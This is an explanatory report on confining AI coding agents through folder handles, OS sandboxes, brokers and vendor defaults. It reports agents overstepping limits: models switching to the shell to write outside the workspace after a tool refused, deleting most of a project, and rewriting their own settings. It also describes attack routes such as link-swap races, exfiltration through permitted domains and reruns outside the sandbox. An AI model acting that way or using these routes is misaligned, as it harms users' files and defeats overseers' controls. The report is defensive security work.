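RESOLVE_BENEATH doesn't stop a path from crossing a mount, a point in the file system where another disk or folder is attached. To block that, the caller has to add RESOLVE_NO_XDEV. Linux also has "magic links", mostly in the /proc folder, which look like symbolic links but may lead directly to an object outside a container. RESOLVE_BENEATH currently blocks them, but Linux man-pages warn that this could change and advise callers to forbid them explicitly. No flag blocks hard links, so openat2 has the same gap as the path check.

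The details are easy to get wrong. Linux's developers modelled RESOLVE_BENEATH on a flag in FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, but a bug in FreeBSD's implementation made that flag effectively insecure. FreeBSD 13 replaced it with an equivalent of RESOLVE_BENEATH.

RESOLVE_BENEATH also doesn't restrict which file inside the folder the tool opens. Suppose a harness allows access to a project folder but protects a password file in it. After the check, an attacker can replace a harmless file with a link to the password file. The lookup stays inside the folder, so RESOLVE_BENEATH allows it. To catch this, the tool has to compare the file it opened with the file it approved.

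### Capsicum and WASI

A program that uses openat2 for some files can still open others in the ordinary way, so its ambient authority remains. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and Kennaway, 2010) presented a framework for FreeBSD that removes this authority from a whole process. Once a process enters capability mode, according to FreeBSD's manual, it can use only the handles and other rights it was explicitly given. Its child processes inherit the restriction, and no process can switch it off once it applies. Ordinary requests to open a path fail, and openat works only for objects under the folder whose handle the process supplies. FreeBSD originally refused ".." in these lookups, but a later change, documented by emaste in *open(2): update ENOTCAPABLE description for .. lookups*, permits it as long as the path stays within that folder.

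A process can also limit what a handle allows. In FreeBSD's example, it keeps the right to read and write a file but gives up the right to change the file's permissions. Capability mode does not restrict handles that the process opened earlier, so a talk at BSDCan, a conference on FreeBSD and related systems, recommended opening everything the program needs before entering capability mode.

Capability mode would suit an agent's file tool well. The tool could open the project folder, enter capability mode and only then accept requests, so a mistake in its path handling could no longer expose the rest of the disk. Compilers and test runners would be a worse fit because they open libraries all over the system by path. Somebody would have to adapt them or start them under a different kind of sandbox.

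WASI applies the same idea to WebAssembly, a format for portable programs that run inside another program, called a runtime. WASI is the set of functions these programs use to reach files and other outside resources. The runtime opens certain folders before the program starts and passes the program their handles, and the program can name files only relative to those pre-opened directories. But the runtime looks up files through an ordinary operating system, so the runtime itself has to prevent the race. Neil points out that not all WASI implementations fully support file-system sandboxing. A developer who relies on pre-opened directories therefore has to know which runtime will run the program.

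### Go's os.Root

Go 1.24, released in early 2025, added a type called os.Root. A programmer opens a folder as a root and calls the root's own functions to read, write, rename and so on. Those functions accept relative paths and follow links within the folder, but return an error if any part of a path leads outside it. On Unix, os.Root keeps a handle to the folder and uses the openat family of functions. On Windows, the open handle also prevents anyone from renaming or deleting the folder.

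According to Go's documentation (2024), os.Root does not block mounts, special files in /proc or device files. Neil explains that it is meant to defend against things ordinary users can create, such as symbolic links, not things that need administrator rights, such as Linux bind mounts. Hard links are a gap by that standard, because ordinary users can create them and os.Root opens them like any other file.

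| Mechanism | Link or ".." that leads out | Hard link to an outside file | Mount inside the folder | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openat2 with RESOLVE_BENEATH | Refuses | Opens | Opens, unless the caller adds a flag | One call |
| Capsicum's capability mode | Refuses | Opens | Opens | The process and its children |
| WASI's pre-opened directories | Refuses, if the runtime is sound | Opens | Depends on the runtime | The WebAssembly program |
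| Go's os.Root | Refuses | Opens | Opens | Calls made through os.Root |

Go's developers have also had to fix os.Root itself. Go's *Improper access to parent directory of root in os* describes a flaw that let os.Root open the folder above the root, but not the files in it. Go (2026) records a race in folder listings that exposed metadata about files outside the root, but not their contents. OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026) describes another race, in the function that changes a file's permissions. Linux silently ignored the option that should have stopped the function from following links. If an attacker replaced the target with a link after os.Root had checked it, the function could change the permissions of a file outside the root.

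The most serious flaw did not require a race. On Unix, os.Root followed a symbolic link out of the folder if the link was the last part of a path ending in a slash, according to Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026), published in July. Go versions 1.25.12 and 1.26.5 fix it. Go compiles its standard library into each program, so updating Go on a machine does not fix tools already built.

These flaws don't justify going back to checking path text, because the developers of os.Root could fix each one for everybody, while developers who write their own path check have to find its mistakes themselves. But the protection a folder handle gives still depends on the code that resolves paths against it being correct.

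### "Names Are Not Objects"

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, October 2026) contains the fullest test of these ideas on coding agents. Commey argues that many attacks on these agents have one cause: a check approves a name, such as a path or a command, and a later step connects that name to a different object. Commey's remedy is to identify the object first, decide whether to approve it, and confirm at the moment of use that it is still the same object. Commey built a macOS prototype, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), on this rule.

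In the threat model, the attacker knows the policy, controls the model, the harness and any code that the agent writes or runs, and may have planted files and links in the project before the session. Commey trusts the operating system and its sandbox, the broker described below, the person who writes the policy and the person who reviews requests. The paper leaves out attacks on the kernel, reviewers whom an attacker persuades to approve something harmful, and secrets that the agent is allowed to read and then encodes in traffic to a permitted address.

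The agent runs in a sandbox called a cell. It can't open files in its own project, use the network or start other programs. It can only send signed requests to the broker, a separate program that acts for it. When the agent asks to read a file, the broker works like this:

1. It resolves the path, including any links, and refuses a result outside the project.
2. It records the inode number, which identifies the file whatever its name, and applies the policy to the resolved path. The policy may allow the request, refuse it or hold it for a person to review.
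3. It starts from a handle to the project folder and opens the resolved path one component at a time. If any component has become a link, the operation fails.
4. It compares the inode number of the file it reached with the one it recorded, and returns the contents only if they match.

To write a file, the broker creates a temporary file in the folder it reached and renames it over the target. If an attacker has put a link in the target's place, the rename replaces the link instead of following it.

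The agent can also ask the broker to run Git or a Python script. The broker runs these in a second sandbox, which it generates from the same policy. Programs in that sandbox cannot create other processes, so a script can't leave anything running in the background. The broker also handles hard links, which the mechanisms in the table above ignore. It holds a read for review if the file has more than one name, and it refuses to run any program while the project contains such a file. This also blocks some harmless projects, such as a repository that a developer cloned from another folder on the same disk.

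Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against five configurations. After each one, a test program checked whether the attack had actually succeeded, for example whether a file outside the project had changed. The attacks covered files (15), programs (21), files left for other tools to run later (8), the network (9), the request protocol (5), approvals (6) and attempts to bypass the broker (10).

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks held for review | Workflows completed |
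|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74 of 74 | 0 | 7 of 7 |
| List of allowed tools and paths | 66 | 0 | 7 |
| The same list, with a sandbox for commands | 56 | 0 | 7 |
| The broker, without the cell | 12 | 13 | 4 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 4 |

The two attacks that beat full ZTAC sent a secret to a permitted address, once encoded and once in two halves. The 14 attacks in the next column fail only if a reviewer rejects them. The suite also replayed 10 published attacks on real products, including GhostApproval. The allowlist stopped none of them, and the allowlist with a command sandbox stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review.

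Commey made 14 further versions of ZTAC to find out which parts mattered, twelve with one protection removed and two with a pair removed. Removing human approval had the largest effect, letting 18 more attacks succeed. Taking the policy's path rules out of the program sandbox let 7 more succeed, and applying the policy to the requested name instead of the resolved file let 5 more succeed. Removing authentication let 3 more succeed, as did removing the stricter network rules. Removing either the step of opening the path one component at a time or the ban on creating processes made no difference, but removing both let the check-to-use race succeed.

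### What ten trials can show

Commey repeated the race ten times in each of five configurations. In each trial, a background program tried to swap a project folder for a link to the user's home folder while the agent kept reading through it for 2.8 seconds. The attack succeeded in all 10 trials with no protection and in none against full ZTAC. It also failed every time when only the component-by-component opening or only the process ban was removed, but it succeeded in all 10 trials when both were removed. An early version of ZTAC had this flaw because, after resolving the path correctly, it opened the canonical path as text and guarded against links only in the last component.

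Ten trials with both protections and ten with neither are plenty to show that the two together make a difference. If they had no effect, the chance of all ten successes falling in the unprotected trials would be 1 in 184,756.

These trials are far too few to show that the race never succeeds. An attack that worked a quarter of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time. A hijacked agent can also keep trying, and an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would more likely than not succeed within a hundred attempts. The absence of successful attacks also doesn't show which of the two protections is stronger.

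How the design works is a better argument for it than the trials are. If the broker refuses every link on the path, a swapped folder makes the read fail regardless of timing. If no background program can exist, nothing the agent started can make the swap. The trials confirm that the code did this, but only for one kind of swap on one machine.

According to Commey, reads are safe because the broker checks the same handle that it reads from. For a write, the broker checks the target and then replaces it in a separate operation. The two act as one step only because the broker handles one request at a time and none of the agent's programs run in between. Commey acknowledges that the developer's own editor could still change the folder between the two. The broker also identifies programs and working directories by path, so a handle doesn't protect those.

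Some of the other results also need caution. Commey designed both the attacks and the defence, used one small Python project, and approximated the sandboxes of commercial agents instead of running them. Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC while building the suite, seven of which involved a mismatch between a name and an object. Commey fixed all eight but says that extending the suite "kept finding new aliases".

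### What the protection cost

ZTAC failed three of the seven workflows, all of which ran normally under the three simpler configurations. It couldn't create a Python virtual environment (a folder that holds a project's own copy of Python and its libraries) or complete a build that started other programs. It also refused a Git command that commits every changed file at once, because the agent could alter those files after a reviewer had approved the commit. Developers do all three regularly, so ZTAC in this form would be hard to use for everyday programming.

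It did better on single operations, completing 43 of 46 with 8 requests for approval. A simulated reviewer granted all 8, so the test didn't measure how real reviewers would respond. Speed was a minor problem. A request that did nothing took 4.0 milliseconds, mostly because the broker saves a record of each request to disk to prevent replays. Running a Python program took 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0.

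Much of the trouble comes from the ban on creating processes, which Commey calls blunt, because builds need to start other programs. The race also failed in all ten trials without the ban, so dropping it and relying on careful opening alone would be reasonable for reads, but writes would lose the guarantee that nothing changes between the two operations. Commey suggests an alternative for Linux, which nobody has yet built into ZTAC. It would use cgroups to guarantee that every process descended from a request ends with it. A build could then start other programs, and none would still be running to interfere with the next request.

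### The same race outside the file system

The gap between check and use can last much longer than a few microseconds. In an early version of ZTAC, the agent could ask to read a link to a harmless test certificate, wait for a reviewer to approve it, point the link at a password file and then use the approval. Commey fixed this by tying each approval to the resolved file as well as to the text of the request. Approvals now also expire after ten minutes and work only once.

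Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers in July and found only two devoted to check-to-use races. One, *Mind the Gap* by Lilienthal and Hong, tested agents on 66 tasks in which something could change between one tool call and the next. The researchers rewrote prompts, monitored the state of outside resources and merged pairs of tool calls into one. Together these reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. The other paper found the race in ten open-source browser agents, because a page can change after the agent decides what to click.

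A folder handle can't solve cases where the agent reads something, thinks about it for several seconds and then acts, because the handle only joins the lookup and the opening of one file. The tool would have to record which version the agent read and reject the action if that version is no longer current. Merging the two tool calls removes the wait, but only works where the model has no decision to make between them.

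Rashidi finds the same pattern in MCP. A client may examine a tool's description when it first connects and then trust the tool on every later call, although the server could have changed what the tool does. According to the survey, researchers who study MCP and those who study races do not cite each other, even though checking again immediately before use might help with both problems. Rashidi traces both to permissions that software checks once and then trusts indefinitely. The survey did not repeat the experiments it reports. Its search was also not exhaustive, so the count of two papers may be low.

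One of Rashidi's examples, CVE-2025-59536, fits less well because nothing changed between a check and a use. Versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Rashidi compares this flaw to a race because the action could get ahead of the check. The remedy is to run the steps in the right order, which a handle does not enforce.

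## What does an operating-system sandbox add when the agent has a shell?

A file tool that resolves every link and opens files through a folder handle controls only the files it opens itself. Shell commands, including any scripts the agent runs, bypass the tool and open files directly through the operating system, with all the ambient authority of the user's account. So even if the tool's path check has no flaws, the agent can often use the shell to print a file that the tool would block.

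A sandbox enforces the limit in the operating system, a container or a virtual machine, so the limit applies to any program that makes a request. An alternative, used by most coding agents, is for the harness to check each command before running it and refuse the dangerous ones, but this has produced poor results.

### What 290 reports of damage have in common

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. "YOLO mode" is a common nickname for letting an agent act without approval. The reports cover 13 harnesses and came from GitHub issues (205), social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The paper excludes duplicates and cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action. It classes 158 reports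 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated exploits, and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

To find the causes, they labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output. A report could have several causes.

| Where the fault lay | Reports | Main categories |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), prompt injection (21) |
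| The harness | 218 | Failed guardrails (147), rigid policy (130) |
| The user's review | 105 | Automatic approval (80), uninformative prompts (31) |

Among the reports of failed guardrails, 77 involve what Zhong and colleagues call the shell loophole. In these cases, the harness blocked, or would have blocked, a read, write or deletion through a built-in tool, but its rule did not cover the same operation through the shell.

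Another 52 reports involved filters that check a command's text. The researchers found (Finding 4) that such filters are unreliable because they don't look at what the command does to files. A filter that blocks the usual deletion command misses several others, as well as a line of Python with the same effect. A filter can also allow a harmless-looking build command that runs a script to delete files or read keys. Longer rule lists have not solved this, although Codex CLI's filter has 120 rules in 4,700 lines of code and VS Code Copilot's has 122 rules in 5,600.

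The remaining category, "sandbox misfit", contains 41 reports in which a sandbox blocked legitimate work, such as tests and builds, or allowed damage to files inside its boundary.

In Finding 5, the same criticism applies to any policy fixed in advance. An agent's needs depend on the task, so a permissive policy allows misuse and a strict one blocks work until users switch it off. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

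The reports support Finding 5 less evenly than Finding 4. In 42% of the 207 incidents and exploits, the harm reached outside the project: damaged system files (15%), damaged user files (14%) and exposed secrets (13%). A fixed limit on where the agent can write applies directly to the first two groups. It does not protect files inside the project, where a backup is more useful than a stricter rule.

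People are more likely to write about an agent that deleted their home directory than about one that worked properly, so these counts show which failures recur but not how often agents cause them. The counts also can't be used to rank products, because popular products with public issue trackers attract more reports. Still, only 21 of the 290 reports involved prompt injection. Most of the damage came from agents that nobody had hijacked, and a sandbox limits the damage from their mistakes just as it does for a hijacked agent.

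### One write, three agents

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, E1, that isolates the shell loophole. The researchers tested Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Google's terminal coding agent, Gemini CLI 0.62.0. Each agent tried to write a harmless marker file outside its workspace with its file tool, with a shell command, through a symbolic link and through a path containing "..". Every run started in a fresh container without an internet connection, and the researchers judged the result by inspecting the container rather than relying on the tool's report.

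In some runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of a model, which shows what each harness blocks regardless of the calls a model might choose. In others, the same real model drove all three agents. The researchers separately tested the default permission mode, an "edits" mode and a "bypass" mode that runs without approval.

| Agent | What stopped the write in default and edits modes | File tool in bypass mode | Shell in bypass mode |
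|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | An approval prompt | Wrote the file | Wrote the file |
| Codex CLI | A sandbox enforced by the kernel | Wrote the file | Wrote the file |
| Gemini CLI | The file tool's own path check | Refused | Wrote the file |

A user who chooses bypass mode has opted out of protection, so the writes by Claude Code and Codex CLI are unsurprising. Gemini CLI's result is more instructive because its file tool still refused the path, including through links and "..", which could lead a user to think that the folder limit remained in force. But in all five runs with the real model, the model wrote the file through the shell. No attacker was involved. In four of the runs, the model switched to the shell to complete its task after the file tool had refused.

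Network access followed the same pattern. Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the address when the model uses their built-in web-fetch tools, but under all three agents a scripted shell command could reach an internal server that the fetch tools blocked.

Li and colleagues say they were not ranking the agents by security, and their design wouldn't support such a ranking. The scripted results are reliable for the versions tested, because a script does the same thing every time. The real-model results are weaker evidence, because five successes in five runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, and another model might have given up after the refusal.

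The paper also applies James Anderson's 1972 test for any mechanism that checks access. The mechanism should check every request, resist tampering by the program it controls, and be simple enough to verify. Instructions in a prompt fail all three criteria. Li and colleagues judge that a sandbox on the host machine meets all three, but for the third they consider only whether somebody can check the policy in advance. The Linux kernel that enforces the policy is far too large for anyone to verify in Anderson's sense.

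### How the limit moves outside the process

On Linux and macOS, a harness typically confines a command like this:

1. The harness works out the limits from the user's settings, such as which folders the command may change.
2. It starts a small launcher program, which asks the kernel to apply those limits to the launcher itself.
3. The launcher replaces itself with the shell. The limits stay in place, and the shell cannot remove them.
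4. Every program that the shell starts inherits the limits.
5. When any of these programs tries to open a file, the kernel checks the limits as well as the account's permissions. If either check fails, the program gets an ordinary error, which the harness passes on to the model.

The kernel can enforce the folder limits without interpreting the shell command. It applies them while opening the file, so another program can't swap a folder for a link between the check and the opening. Hard links are still a weakness, because an existing hard link inside the project leads to the outside file under a permitted name.

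The harness is still responsible for the first step. Codex and Cursor both had flaws in this step that let the model choose the root.

**Landlock** is a Linux feature, available since version 5.13, that lets an ordinary program give up access to parts of the disk. The program passes handles for certain folders to the kernel, along with the actions to allow beneath each. It can add restrictions later but never remove them. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, a third-party guide to Codex's source code, describes a typical set of rules that makes the whole disk readable but only the project and one system device writable. On an older kernel, Codex applies only the restrictions that kernel supports.

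**Namespaces** give a process its own version of something that programs normally share, such as the list of attached folders or network connections. Bubblewrap, a small open-source program, uses them to build a new file tree for a command and attaches host folders to it as read-only or writable. If bubblewrap attaches no folder at a path, the command finds nothing there. Claude Code gives each command a network namespace with no connection of its own, so the command's traffic has to go through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox.

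Attaching folders works less well for files that do not exist yet. Claude Code stops a command from creating a forbidden settings file by placing an empty read-only file at that path while the command runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, a session that ends abruptly can leave the empty file behind, which makes later attempts to save settings there fail.

**Seccomp** is a Linux filter on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. It can check which call a program makes and the numbers passed with it, but not the text of a path, so it cannot enforce a folder limit. Harnesses use it to block whole categories of action. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes Codex as using seccomp to block the network and Landlock to limit file access. Before installing the filter, Codex sets a permanent flag that stops the command from gaining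 extra rights by starting a program that runs as the administrator.

**Seatbelt** is the sandbox built into macOS. The harness starts the command with a profile, a list of rules about files, network connections and messages to other applications. The kernel enforces the profile on the command and its child processes. Without rules on messages, a confined command could use them to make an unconfined application act for it. Claude Code blocks such messages by default.

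**Containers** combine namespaces with a separate file tree, so the agent sees only the container's own files and any host folders someone attaches. Running the whole harness inside the container also confines the file tools. A **virtual machine** adds more isolation by running its own kernel. Code that breaks that kernel must still get through the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host.

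| Mechanism | What it restricts | Do child processes inherit it? | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Access to folders and, on newer kernels, some network connections | Yes, permanently | The Linux kernel and the harness's rules |
| Namespaces with bubblewrap | Which folders, processes and networks exist for the command | Yes | The kernel, bubblewrap and the list of attached folders |
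| Seccomp | Which system calls a program can make | Yes, permanently | The kernel and the filter's completeness |
| Seatbelt | Files, network and messages to other applications | Yes | The macOS kernel and the profile |
| Container | Everything outside the container that nobody attached | Yes | The host's kernel, the container software and whatever is attached |
| Virtual machine | Everything outside the machine that nobody shared with it | Yes, for every program in it | The hypervisor and whatever is shared |

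The programs a command starts inherit its sandbox restrictions, but programs already running outside the sandbox don't, even if they accept requests from the command. The usual example is Docker, whose command-line program only passes instructions to a background service with wide powers over the machine. Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed command contact that service effectively gives the command access to the host.

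### Confined writes, broad reads

Deny-by-default rules let a program open only files on a list of permitted paths. Allow-by-default rules let it open any file that isn't on a list of forbidden paths. If a new file appears that nobody has listed, deny-by-default rules protect it but may interrupt the work, while allow-by-default rules expose it without anyone noticing. Hardy rejected a list of forbidden files for the same reason.

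Coding agents commonly block writes by default and allow reads by default. With Claude Code's sandbox on, a command can write only to the working directory, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but it can read the entire computer except certain denied directories. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credential files to deny, so a sandboxed command can read login keys unless the user has blocked them. The Codex rules that OpenOxide describes allow equally broad read access.

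Limiting where programs can write breaks much less than limiting what they can read. Compilers and test runners read libraries and settings all over the system, and nobody has a complete list of them, but most write only to the project and temporary folders.

Letting an agent's commands read most files is acceptable only if they can't send the data out. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced Claude Code's sandbox, called for both file and network limits for this reason. But it also claimed that a compromised Claude Code could not steal the user's login keys. By default, sandboxed commands can read those keys, so the claim depends entirely on the network limit. In its current documentation, Anthropic is more careful, saying that the sandbox is not a complete isolation boundary and that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let stolen data out.

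An optional Claude Code setting stops sandboxed commands from reading the home directory and other places that hold users' files, while leaving the working folders readable. This protects most private material without requiring a list of every system library. NVIDIA's agent sandbox, OpenShell, goes further by using Landlock to limit reads to declared paths.

### What the main coding agents do by default

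The first two rows of this table come from the vendors' documentation, and the others come from the comparison by Zhong and colleagues. These products change quickly.

| Agent | Sandbox for shell commands | Mechanism | File tools outside the project | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on | Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, none on native Windows | Follow separate permission rules | Anthropic, October 2026 |
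| Codex CLI | On | Bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, a separate sandbox on Windows | Ask before editing | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | Off until the user turns it on | Docker | Refuse | Zhong and colleagues, 2026 |
| Cursor | On, with an offer to rerun failed commands outside it | Landlock | Allow | Zhong and colleagues, 2026 |
| OpenCode | None | None | Ask | Zhong and colleagues, 2026 |
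| VS Code Copilot | Off until the user turns it on | Bubblewrap | Refuse | Zhong and colleagues, 2026 |

Zhong and colleagues list Landlock for Codex, while OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* names bubblewrap and seccomp. The two sources probably describe different versions of Codex, since OpenAI moved the Linux sandbox to bubblewrap in version 0.115. OpenOxide describes Landlock as an older method that Codex keeps for machines without bubblewrap.

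By default, commands run by Codex can write to the workspace and temporary folders but can't access the network. Codex also makes three folders inside the workspace read-only, including .git, where Git keeps a project's history. An agent can therefore edit the code, but an ordinary commit has to run outside the sandbox. If the workspace isn't under version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

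Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The file tools, hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments) and MCP servers on the user's machine all run outside it. A read restriction in the sandbox settings therefore stops shell commands from reading a file, but doesn't stop the built-in Read tool. The University of Vermont's guidance for its own users describes the same division. A permission rule that denies reading is a better way to hide a file, because it applies to the Read tool and Claude Code also adds it to the sandbox's configuration.

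Claude Code's sandbox can also fail to apply when the user expects it. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can request to rerun it outside. In the default mode the user has to approve this, but in bypass mode the command runs without a prompt, so a hijacked agent could leave the sandbox without the user's approval. A standing rule that lets a command run without approval also lets it run outside the sandbox. Anyone relying on the sandbox against prompt injection needs both the strict setting that disables these reruns and the setting that stops Claude Code from starting without its sandbox.

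To bring everything under one limit, Anthropic suggests running Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's standalone sandbox program. The standalone program allows no network access and very few writes at first. The user then has to allow writes to the project folder and to Claude Code's configuration folders, where the harness saves its state. An outer sandbox cannot distinguish the harness saving a setting from a hijacked agent changing one, so the inner limits remain useful.

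### NVIDIA's controls

The most specific public advice comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, whose AI Red Team attacks agents to find their weaknesses. In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* listed three controls as mandatory.

The first control blocks network connections except to known, necessary addresses. Without it, a hijacked agent can send out secrets or give the attacker a remote connection to the machine. The second uses the operating system to block writes outside the workspace. Some files in a home directory run automatically when the user opens a terminal, so code an agent adds to one runs later, outside the sandbox. The third blocks writes to the agent's configuration files everywhere, including inside the project. Hooks and MCP settings can start programs outside the sandbox, and a poisoned settings file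 in a shared repository affects everyone who copies the repository.

NVIDIA's third rule is unusually strict because the user cannot approve an exception through the agent and has to edit the file personally. Li and colleagues found that all three agents could write to their own settings files in bypass mode, and that Gemini CLI could also do so in edits mode. Claude Code's sandbox now blocks shell commands from changing such files, even when a rule permits writing to the folder that contains them.

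NVIDIA recommends six further controls:

- Block reads outside the workspace, because they let an attacker explore the machine and collect private data.
- Put the whole editor and everything it starts in the sandbox, since hooks and MCP servers often run outside it.
- Use a virtual machine or something similar, because most sandboxes share the host's kernel and agents run arbitrary code that could attack it.
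- Ask the user every time an action would break the limits, and never remember the answer.
- Supply only the credentials that a task needs instead of letting the sandbox inherit them all.
- Destroy and recreate the sandbox regularly, so that old code and secrets don't pile up in it.

E1 illustrates the reason for enforcing all this in the operating system. A harness can inspect a tool call, but once the call starts another program, the harness does not monitor or control what that program does.

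Blocking reads outside the permitted folder is only a recommendation, although most people would expect a folder limit to cover reads as well as writes. Leaving it optional makes sense if the network control holds, because a secret that an agent reads but cannot send anywhere does less harm. If the network control is loose, the sandbox needs to limit reads tightly.

The rule against remembering approvals is the hardest to follow. NVIDIA argues that if approvals are remembered, a user who once allows a change to a startup file also allows an attacker's later change to it. But NVIDIA also warns that people who see too many prompts stop reading them, and Zhong and colleagues found automatic approval in 80 of their reports. Both concerns can be met only if approval requests are rare. NVIDIA tries to keep them rare by allowing free reading and writing in the workspace (except for configuration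 files), permitting a few listed operations outside it, and asking about the rest. It also blocks access to a list of sensitive files, and users cannot override that block.

NVIDIA based the advice on its team's experience and published no measurements with it. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reported on six months of testing several agents and found that network limits had slowed the attackers and made their results less reliable. The team reported little success with defences that use a second model to judge commands. That model tends to approve installing a package or running tests because developers do both all day, but either can run an attacker's code. This is relevant to Claude Code's "auto" mode, in which a model decides whether a failed command may rerun outside the sandbox.

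The July article also advises avoiding command-line tools where possible and keeping the agent's writable files in places where no code runs. This advice suits the chat assistants used in most of the tests. A coding agent has to run the code it has just written, so it needs the sandbox instead.

### What a sandbox costs in daily use

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. There are fewer prompts because commands can run without approval inside the sandbox, where the operating system contains them. Anthropic didn't publish the number of users, the kinds of task or how many commands failed, so another team can't use the figure to predict its own reduction.

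The failures are easier to find. Anthropic's own troubleshooting advice covers these cases, among others:

| Task | What goes wrong in Claude Code's sandbox | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Docker commands | They don't work | Run selected ones outside the sandbox |
| Tests with Jest, a JavaScript tool | They hang or fail because of a helper program that watches files | Turn the helper off |
| Database clients | Most can't connect, even to a permitted address | Run the script that needs them outside |
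| Git over SSH, on macOS | It fails even when the address is permitted | Use HTTPS, or run Git's network commands outside |
| Some cloud tools, on macOS | They may fail to verify secure connections | Run them outside |

The remedy in most rows is to run the most powerful commands outside the sandbox. If a user exempts a script inside the project, the agent can edit the script and then run it with the user's full access. Anthropic advises adding a single folder or address to the sandbox's permissions when that is enough, and keeping exemptions narrow when it isn't.

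Zhong and colleagues found the same pressure in their reports. Sandboxes had blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. The harness then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox, and after repeated offers some users turned the sandbox off altogether. The cause is partly technical, since a process under Landlock can't regain access it has given up, and bubblewrap and Docker fix the set of visible folders at the start. The harness can't add a missing folder while a command is running, so it has to restart the command with wider limits or none.

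OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex inside the sandbox and restricts its network access, but for convenience it automatically adds a general development folder to the writable area. Staff should then see fewer prompts when their work crosses from one project to another. However, the folder is likely to hold many projects, so an agent working on one could damage the others.

Zhong and colleagues propose a different tradeoff in YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the disk. A command runs without approval, but YoloFS holds back its changes until the user accepts them. If the command tries to read a sensitive file, YoloFS pauses that read and asks the user about the file by name. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and users had fewer questions to answer. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, agents noticed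 and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the changes were still waiting for the user's review.

The researchers were testing their own system. The user also still has to answer those questions correctly, because holding back changes can't undo the agent's having read a secret. But a question about a particular key file is much easier to answer than one about a long shell command.

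## How are passwords and keys kept from an agent that must read the project?

Anyone who copies a password, key or access token can use it to pose as its owner. Whether a folder limit keeps these from an agent depends on where they are stored. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes s1ngularity, malware that attackers spread through packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The malware searched developers' machines for .env files, SSH keys (which log in to remote machines), cloud settings, npm and GitHub tokens, and cryptocurrency wallets. If it found an AI coding agent installed, it used the agent to search.

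Many of these secrets are in fixed places in the home folder, where the tools that use them look for them. SSH keys are normally in the .ssh folder and Amazon cloud logins in .aws. If the root is a project folder, these files are outside it, and the agent can't reach them as long as the limit applies to reads and to every tool. Often it doesn't, since Claude Code and Codex let sandboxed commands read almost the whole disk by default.

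Other secrets are inside the project. Many programs load their settings from a file called .env, which may contain a database password or the key to a payment service. A folder limit lets the agent read this file because it is inside the root.

Environment variables are named settings that each program receives from the program that started it. If a developer keeps a GitHub token in a variable and starts the harness from the same terminal, the harness receives the token and normally passes it on to every command the agent runs. Because the variable isn't a file, a command can read it without requesting a path, so a path check can't block the read.

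A secret that an agent reads also spreads without any attacker. It becomes part of the transcript, which the harness sends to the model's provider. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists other places where copies can remain, including logs, the agent's long-term memory, error messages and code that the agent writes. The owner can't be sure of deleting every copy, so the practical remedy is to replace the secret.

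### Hiding a project's own secrets

Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, lists 30 design decisions that the builder of a harness has to make, based mainly on Joshi's experience of building one called Crewroom. The entry on credentials separates secrets that a harness can recognise by location, such as SSH keys, from those it can recognise only by name, such as .env files. Joshi says the harness should hide secrets in fixed locations from every command and file tool, in every permission mode.

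There is no such rule for .env files, because allowing and restricting access both have drawbacks. If the agent can read the file, ordinary work continues, but planted text can steer the agent into reading the passwords. If the harness refuses access or asks for approval each time, the passwords are safer, but some work stops.

In one of Joshi's worked cases, a developer's change hid credential files by name as well as by location, and it passed a security review that measured only what the change blocked. A later review tested ordinary tasks and found that an agent working in a subfolder could no longer read the .env file at the top of its repository. Agents also could not read the .env files of projects stored under a hidden or synchronised folder. Joshi now recommends running a fixed set of everyday tasks after every security change and comparing the harness's decisions with those it made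 before the change.

Hiding .env from the agent doesn't protect the passwords in it if the project's tests can still read the file. The agent runs the tests and can usually edit them, so it could add a line that prints a password. The safest .env file contains nothing valuable, for instance only the password to a test database.

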